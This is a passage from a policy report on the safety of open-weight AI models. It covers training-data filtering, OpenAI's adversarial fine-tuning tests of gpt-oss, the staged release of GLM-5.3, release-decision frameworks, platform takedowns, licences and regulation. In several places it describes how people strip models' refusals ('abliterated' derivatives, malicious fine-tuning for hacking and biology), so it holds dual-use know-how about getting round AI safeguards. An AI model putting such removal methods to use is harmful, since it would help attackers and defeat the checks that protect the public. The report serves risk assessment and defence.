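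O'Brien and colleagues tested whether adding false information to the training data would help more than filtering alone, and found no convincing improvement. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors in them, and mixed the results into the last part of training. In many cases the models even scored higher on dangerous biology after fine-tuning on the false papers. The team suspects that the models still learned enough biology vocabulary from these papers to guess better on the tests.

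A more successful approach is to make the model worse at a subject while it is still learning everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them.

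They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such papers. The table shows how many thousands of tokens this took. The middle column covers models with both the filter and RMU, the unlearning method in the TAR comparison.

| Weights in the model | Filter only | Filter, then unlearning | Filter and suppression during training |
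|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 150 | 2,090 |

In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. General ability hardly declined, though biology, the subject closest to medicine, lost more than other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model than for the others, so the results across sizes are not perfectly comparable.

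Even the best result in the table, two million tokens, is only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's training data. It is also far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, because the two studies defined a successful attack differently. Learning to predict medical papers is probably much easier than learning to answer expert questions about them, since a model can pick up a paper's style before its content. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well beyond this point, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with only the filter, but no worse than models trained with Rathi and Radford's finer method, which removes individual words instead of whole documents.

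### Do the results hold for larger models?

Most studies from 2026 used models smaller than the 6.9-billion-weight ones in Deep Ignorance. Rathi and Radford used models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues used models with up to 5 billion. According to Maiwald and colleagues, both teams found that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same effect in a different kind of model.

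Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, studied protein models, which learn from the chemical sequences of proteins much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins hardly changed. The gap widened because unfiltered models improve quickly on viral proteins as they grow, and filtered ones improve slowly.

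Restoring the lost ability also cost more in larger models, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of GPU time, plus the removed sequences. The developers of the open biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open both left out certain viral data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues did not attack those two models, but their result suggests that the precaution mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill to undo it.

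The studies disagree about whether larger models need a larger fraction of their original training to recover what filtering removed. The protein models did, but Rathi and Radford did not find this in language models. The question matters because the models that worry governments are much larger than the ones studied. GLM-5.3 has 46 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A larger model may also learn more from each document, including any dangerous ones that slip past a filter. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need stricter filtering.

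### What developers use in their own releases

Several developers of widely used models filter their training data for safety. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as examples, and OpenAI reports filtering for gpt-oss. In a blog post about the *Deep Ignorance* study, EleutherAI complains that none of the providers describe how they filter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer removed 8 percent of the documents or a few hundred web pages. The gpt-oss filter seems to have achieved little, since Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective.

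Tamper-resistant training seems to have remained a research method. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, call it promising but so far hard to make robust. If Z.ai used a method like this on GLM-5.3, it did not stop Anthropic from removing the model's refusals. Thinking Machines does not rely on refusals in its open-weight models. It calls the removal of dangerous abilities, whether through the data or later training, "an active research question rather than an established solution".

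Cost may explain part of this caution. A developer can test a new defence in days if it is added after training, but has to complete a long and expensive training run to find out whether a data filter worked. If the filter removed too much, the developer may have to train the model again.

Some researchers are working on a method that would avoid this choice between two complete models. During training, they steer the dangerous knowledge into a small, separate part of the weights. The developer can delete that part from the released version and give only vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, API access to the complete model. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale so far.

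## How can a developer test and stage a release?

No safeguard stored in the weights reliably survives fine-tuning, so a developer has to base its release decision on what other people could turn the model into. It can estimate this by attacking its own model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. It can also widen access in steps, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in 2026, so that it can still stop at any point before the weights are public.

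### Testing what the model could become

Developers often report how many harmful requests a new open-weight model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this describes only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. A 99 percent refusal rate on questions about nerve agents doesn't show whether the model has learned a great deal about them or almost nothing.

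Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, distinguish two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The simpler kind trains the model to stop refusing requests, which reveals the capabilities it already has. The other kind also trains the model to get better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. This costs far more, so the developer has to decide how much skill and money to assume an attacker has.

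They imagined an attacker who had expert knowledge, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That GPU budget is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

The researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests by rewarding answers that complied. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it could still answer science questions about as well as before.

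For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss specialist data and trained it to use a web browser while it worked. Early tests showed it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into instructions from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert scores in the table come partly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

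| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and open-weight models | Altered gpt-oss and human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| Errors in published instructions | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Written questions about making a biological weapon | Below o3 | About level with all three | Above the experts (about 20%) |
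| Errors in unpublished instructions | Below o3 | Clearly above all three | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

The altered model was good at written questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill an attacker would need in the laboratory. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

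The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help.

Removing refusals did not improve results here, because the original model never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either, and the model did not try to use it in 74 percent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too soon. Training on hacking puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses.

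Under its internal rules, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. This finding and the comparison with other open-weight models contributed to the decision to publish the weights in August 2025. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but that product was closed, so OpenAI could put filters and monitoring around it.

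OpenAI also had three outside parties review the method: SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and added the test with unpublished instructions as a result. It had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

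### What the study could not rule out

A failed attack does not show that a stronger one would fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. For instance, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and other researchers have got better results by having several AI agents divide the work. An attacker might also continue pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, though this might achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology data sets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

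Repeated attempts could also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching downloaded source code for flaws can try that many times, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off an alarm long before then.

The gpt-oss study did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes its conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious, since fine-tuned rivals might have matched or beaten that model. For the same reason, the study did not establish how dangerous existing open-weight models were.

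Test scores also don't directly show how much a model helps a person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes trials that measure this by comparing a group of people given access to a model with a group that has none. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on automatic tests, most of which were harmless substitutes for the steps of an attack.

The result of the comparison also depended on when it was made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the altered gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing and were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss then seemed to add less risk, although the model itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk, so that they notice a gradual rise.

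The baseline has moved much further since then. No model in OpenAI's tests could complete a simulated network attack unaided in August 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten in AISI's tests in 2026. The networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer that used the 2025 models as its baseline today would greatly overstate what a new release adds. It would also learn little about how its model compares with the current frontier from finding that the model was weaker than o3.

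### Have other developers published such tests?

In a review first published in October 2025, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria they proposed for testing such models, and most met none.

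Before publishing Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of it to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the same conclusion, but neither the model card nor the company's other account of the tests includes the altered versions' scores, so outsiders cannot check how close the comparison was.

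For every kind of malicious use they considered, the developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, tested copies whose refusals had been removed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a security company, the Swiss defence department's cyber campus and the government's Spiez laboratory had early access. The safety lead's recommendation then informed the decision on whether to release the model.

These tests are useful, but they cover less than OpenAI's. Both developers describe removing refusals, and OpenAI also tried to teach its model new dangerous skills. Testing the effect of such training matters a great deal for a model like GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability comes largely from later training. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists three sets of hacking scores but no results for a version with its refusals removed or with further training in hacking. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. An article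 in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point, notes that developers have no obligation to publish their safety results.

### What did two weeks achieve for GLM-5.3?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after tests with selected security partners and more work on the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

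While Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, customers could already pay to use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still private, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a price for access through Z.ai's API. During this period, Z.ai could filter customers' requests and close their accounts.

Z.ai could still have cancelled the release during those two weeks. If a partner had found that the model could shut down a common type of power-station controller, for example, Z.ai could have withheld the weights and warned the manufacturer. But it had promised a release date without saying publicly what test result would make it miss that date. The model card also doesn't describe what the partners found, so it is hard to tell whether the tests could have changed the decision.

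The delay gave defenders little time compared with the nearly five months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview. The partners' testing also can't explain Z.ai's long list of flaws in other people's software, since Axios reports that the list appeared on the day of the announcement.

Z.ai also used the time to work on safeguards, but users published versions of the model without its refusals within days of the release.

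The delay may have mattered more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. A competitor can now do the same without looking unusually timid. Wagner is not neutral, however, because Concordia AI later wrote a framework for such releases with Z.ai.

Thinking Machines had held back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, for about as long a few weeks earlier. It previewed the model on 15 July and said it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 30 July as the release date.

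### Steps between an API and a download

A developer can offer several kinds of access before it publishes the weights, and it can stay with any of them. Thinking Machines recommends moving to the next one only when the evidence supports it.

| Kind of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| API for vetted partners | Use the model, for example to find flaws in their own software | Choose the users, read their requests and end access |
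| API for everyone | Use the model | Filter, monitor and ban |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also alter a copy on the provider's machines | Monitor the copy and withdraw it |
| Weights for approved researchers | Examine and change the whole model | Choose the recipients, but not recover a leaked copy |
| Published weights | Use, change and share the model | Publish corrections and warnings |

A developer can learn the most about what will happen after release from hosted fine-tuning, because customers can change the model while the developer watches. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning to rehearse a release would normally not restrict the training examples, since it wants to see realistic misuse. This makes sense only if the developer watches closely and can act quickly. An attacker who expects the weights in two weeks has a good reason to wait, so seeing little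 misuse during the trial is weak evidence that nobody plans to misuse the model.

Giving the weights to approved researchers lets them study how safeguards fail, which they cannot do properly through an API. But a single recipient can leak the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Some methods would let users run part of a model without having all of it. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user's computer has to contact the server for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers from what the server sends back. A developer could also lock a model to particular secure chips, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Existing encryption systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper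 and colleagues, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

### Green, yellow and red

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 connects such tests and steps to a release decision. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should set lower limits on dangerous capability for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The provider of a closed model can accept a somewhat more dangerous model because its filters and bans stop some misuse.

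They want developers to consider together where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do, and how well society could cope. Society's ability to cope can change whether a release is acceptable, even if the model stays the same. A release that would be reckless while hospitals run unpatched software may be acceptable a year later, after they have updated it.

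Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like those of an AI developer. Ordinary users can download what a professional team has altered, so the developer should judge the model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, rather than assess each group separately.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, so the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit set in the framework and the risk is unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release. If new evidence puts a model in the red zone after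 its weights are published, other organisations have to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the limits should be. They ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each of the four considerations, and they accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. This flexibility is reasonable when the evidence is so uncertain, but it also lets a developer that wants to release its model rate it green.

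Three of the framework's eight authors work at Z.ai, whose reputation depends on the kind of release the rules cover, so the company has an obvious interest in the result. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, citing Z.ai's own post on X. Involving a developer does have advantages, since it knows which rules are workable and may be more willing to follow rules it helped write. The framework also calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 does not report any.

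### One model through the decision

Suppose a company wants to publish a new model and tests it by having it attack a simulated office network 20 times. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version tested | Successful attacks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| New model as the company plans to release it | 1 |
| New model without refusals | 5 |
| New model without refusals, after training in hacking | 9 |
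| Best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way | 6 |

The company would accept up to 12 successes for a closed service, where it could monitor and ban customers, but only six for published weights. The planned version is far below both limits. However, the company has to use the worst case, which is nine, so the model is not green. Better refusal training would not change this, because the company got that result after removing the refusals.

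Next, the company asks how much the release would add. The difference between nine successes and six could easily be chance. The company would need about 160 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a 45 percent success rate from a 30 percent one. Suppose it runs them and the difference is real. Its biology tests show nothing beyond what existing models can do, so no result puts the model in the red zone. If the altered model had given novices workable help with a known pathogen, the company would have suspended the release regardless of the hacking results.

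The model is yellow, so the company gives vetted defenders access for six weeks. They find 300 serious flaws in widely used software. By the end of the six weeks, users have received fixes for 240, but the other 60 are in factory equipment that its owners rarely update. The company now has a good reason to keep the weights private and offer an API and hosted fine-tuning instead while the owners disconnect or protect that equipment.

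Then a competitor publishes a model that also succeeds nine times out of 20. Releasing the company's model would now add almost nothing, and keeping its weights private would no longer protect the factories much. Such comparisons don't show a gradual rise, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit. The company could do this by also comparing its model with the best open-weight model from a year earlier, which might have succeeded only once.

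## What can platforms and governments do after release?

Once a model's weights are public, other companies can still refuse to host them, run the model for customers, rent out machines for it or distribute apps built on it. These refusals make misuse less convenient, but they don't affect copies that people already have and run on their own hardware. Governments can regulate these companies and developers, and fund defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

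### Who can still step in?

Suppose a fraudster wants to write fake bank emails with a stripped model.

| Who can act | What they can stop | How the fraudster gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform, such as Hugging Face | Downloads of a particular file | Finds the file on another site or as a torrent |
| Company that runs models for others | Requests it recognises as fraud, and the customer's account | Changes hosts or runs a private copy |
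| Company that rents out GPUs | The customer's use of its machines | Rents elsewhere or runs a small model at home |
| App store | An app built on the model | Uses a website instead |
| Payment company | Sales of access to the model | Uses a free copy |

A company that rents out GPUs usually knows who is paying and for how long, but not what the customer is running. The 2,200 GPU hours Anthropic spent stripping GLM-5.3 would keep an eight-GPU server busy for about eleven and a half days, much like an ordinary job for a small business. Gomes proposes chips that produce a signed record of what they run, with limits on how much computing anyone can do without one. This might expose a large hidden operation. But older chips lack the feature, the records could threaten users' privacy, and a record that a chip ran a language model would not show what someone asked it.

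Payment companies can have a large effect on which models a platform hosts. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised to preserve the models by copying them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the removals, which also gave other users time to make copies. Without that notice, fewer models would have been preserved, but anyone who had already downloaded one could still have uploaded it elsewhere.

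### What has Hugging Face removed?

Hugging Face forbids content designed to damage systems, break into them or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had made and advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Makers use "abliterated" for models that have undergone refusal ablation.

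A month later, Stokel-Walker found that Audnai was still offering another stripped GLM-5.3, for which users had to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different account described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

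The rule is hard to apply partly because of the word "designed". Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it a tool for breaking into computers, so the decision depends heavily on how the maker describes the model. If Audnai's two versions of GLM-5.3 have similar weights, the removal changed little besides how the model was advertised. But the derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" seems to break the rule even by its maker's own description. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act case by case on content outside its listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that this clause gives no criteria for doing so.

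The code-sharing site GitHub has a clearer rule, *Active Malware or Exploits*, which allows code that has both harmful and legitimate uses and restricts a particular item only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This works for software that investigators can find on victims' machines, but it would work less well on Hugging Face because abuse of a language model is much harder to trace.

A platform could afford to check the openly labelled models. The security company ThreatDown counted 822 new ones on Hugging Face in April 2026, the highest monthly figure it found, up from 75 in July 2025. If a reviewer needed an hour for each, five full-time employees could keep up. But a strict rule would encourage makers to drop the label, and their models would then be hard to find among the more than three million on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a way to search for unlabelled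 ones. The method maps which models and data sets each model comes from, then uses a few known cases to estimate which others lack safeguards. A model trained on conversations with every refusal deleted is a likely candidate. A platform would still have to test the candidates, since a model's origins don't prove how it behaves.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) to keep the platform open to models from every developer and not to require Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (Axios, 2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will still steer developers towards its own products, and points out that Nvidia will see which models are becoming popular.

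The purchase could make moderation looser or stricter. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the library large, but it also has more to lose from a scandal than a small company does. European and British regulators were already paying attention to Hugging Face after the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the platform. Seven made fake nude pictures without the testers trying to get around safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

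### What would a ban on stripped versions also stop?

A company testing whether its email filter catches AI-written fraud needs a model that will write fraudulent emails. Researchers who test a model's safeguards make versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and other researchers can check their results more easily if they can download the same files.

A ban would also need to define which models it covers. Banning every model that does not refuse harmful requests would include ordinary base models. If the ban covered only models from which someone had removed refusals, it would exempt Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in the British hacking tests. It would still cover a three-billion-weight model that had its refusals removed but contains very little information about hacking.

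Opinions differ on whether the legitimate uses justify free distribution. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the safeguard-removal program Heretic, says most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi wants a middle way that lets people study and customise models without removing every safeguard. These views appear in 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese summary of Transformer's investigation. Weidmann has an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody has good data on what most downloaders do.

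A platform could base its rules on what a model can do. It might leave small stripped models freely available, require proof of identity to download stripped versions of the strongest models, and remove any that their makers advertise for crime. Someone who passed the check could still leak the file, but a curious student would be less likely to get it, and the check would take a security company only a few minutes.

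### What can a licence enforce?

A licence permits use of a model on certain conditions. It works best against a company with a known address and something to lose. If a large firm used Kimi K2 in a popular product without displaying the model's name, Moonshot could spot the breach by looking at the product and sue. A platform can also cite a breach of licence as a reason to remove a derivative model.

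A private user who breaks a licence is much harder to catch. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to altered versions that people upload. A licence is also unlikely to deter a fraudster who targets bank customers.

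Some licences hardly restrict use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Z.ai therefore cannot object under that licence when someone removes the model's refusals.

### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires them to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers do not have to provide the documentation if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training data summary.

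This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token would exceed this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Even if the weights are public, the developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, though reporting may be difficult once others have downloaded the model.

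The limit is easy to apply, but it measures the effort that went into a model rather than the harm the model can do. Gomes points out that smaller models, which people can run and alter at home, may stay below the limit.

**United States.** In 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety.

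He signed a new one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists its three parts: better defences for government computers, a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models, and enforcement against criminal misuse. The order also rules out mandatory licensing of models, according to Carahsoft's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary from a company that sells technology to the government.

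On 4 August, the White House described its voluntary plan for vetting AI models to leading AI companies. The plan leaves out American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities would go to the government for testing. China's state news agency reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) that open-weight models could come under review later if their capabilities jump.

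The exemption reflects how far American open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But it also means the government reviews releases a company could still withdraw and not the release of weights, which is permanent. Many details are uncertain because the White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

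**China.** China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models alike, but *Beyond the Binary* says they mainly aim to control content and protect intellectual property and users' rights. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they have little effect on someone abroad who downloads Kimi K3. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, pays more attention to open models. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2026, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. These recommendations do not set a capability level above which a developer must keep the weights private.

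### Who is responsible for an altered model?

Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and publishes the result. A company builds a medical chatbot on it, and the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose.

Under the AI Act, someone who changes a model can take on the duties of its provider. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could arguably meet that test. But in its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests a simpler test based on whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

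Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Even if each of Anthropic's GPUs had made 10¹⁵ calculations a second without a pause, 2,200 GPU hours would have produced only 7.9 × 10²¹, about 420 times less. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous changes are among those that need the least computation.

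The patient would probably have a better claim against the company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive exempts free software that people supply outside a business, which would probably protect the hobbyist. The original developer could argue that the defect came from a change it did not control.

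Such laws give companies a good reason to test what they download. They do much less about deliberate misuse, because criminals are already liable and the police still have to find them. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who else should be held responsible when someone alters an open-weight model to do harm.

### Should governments restrict the most capable releases?

Toh and Jain want public access to shrink as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They divide models into three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Stronger research models might require registration. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, whose weights would stay private. An independent body would define the tiers so that developers did not judge their own products.

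The main argument for the proposal is that no one is required to test the altered copies people make of a published model, and no one can withdraw them. The proposal would keep most of the benefits of openness for weaker models, but it depends on the body setting the threshold correctly and updating it as models that once needed a data centre begin to run on a laptop.

Opponents fear that restrictions would hurt honest users most. Gomes argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to foreign providers or informal channels, where oversight is weaker. He also cites a count that found public cloud regions, the groups of data centres where customers can rent computers, in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. A country without GPUs can't train a strong model of its own, and without open weights it would depend on a few foreign companies.

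His evidence that people evade restrictions is less direct. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around rules when they want something badly enough, but not how many would do so if the newest weights were unavailable while older ones were free.

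National rules also have limited reach. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people in other countries. Raschka's December figures support him. The best American open-weight model was further behind the closed models than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so an American ban on open releases would not have widened the gap between open and closed models. A Chinese ban would have widened it from 93 days to at most 177, giving defenders up to 84 more days.

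An agreement between the United States and China would do more than a rule in either country. Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in September 2026. But China would have to give up more under an agreement, because its developers have built their international following on open weights.

The United States also has some influence over Chinese models, because Hugging Face, an American company, distributes them. A law could require the platform to check users' identities before they download the strongest models. Developers could respond by moving their models to ModelScope, a Chinese library. Foreign users would then have to find the files on a less familiar site, which might deter a casual fraudster but not a criminal group.

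Stoica's objection is weaker for a model far ahead of every other open one, because withholding its weights keeps the abilities that other open models lack from becoming widely available until a competitor catches up.

### Defences that work against any copy

Some protections work without anyone knowing which model was involved. A bank that holds large transfers to new recipients for a day protects its customers from a fake email whether Claude, Llama or a person wrote it. Someone who wants to build a virus from published instructions may need to order DNA, and a supplier that compares every order with a list of dangerous sequences can refuse any that match. The DNA check works only if nearly all suppliers use it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

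Executive Order 14409 puts some of this into policy by directing agencies to strengthen federal systems and work with private companies on theirs, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July the White House also launched a clearinghouse with industry for software flaws, as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. The clearinghouse could keep companies from separately investigating the same flaw, but it would also collect unrepaired flaws in one place, making it an attractive target for spies.

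Open-weight models can help with these defences. Nvidia has formed an alliance whose members share open models and other tools for security work. A hospital could use such a model to check its own programs, but it would still need staff to make the repairs. Tse and colleagues say open releases reduce the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new abilities. Public money would probably do the most good at hospitals, schools and small towns, which have valuable data and few security staff.

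Sexual images made without consent need a different response, because victims can't protect themselves by repairing a system. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish these images, including those made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim does not have to prove which model made the picture, but someone has to find it before requesting its removal, and copies in private chats may never be found.
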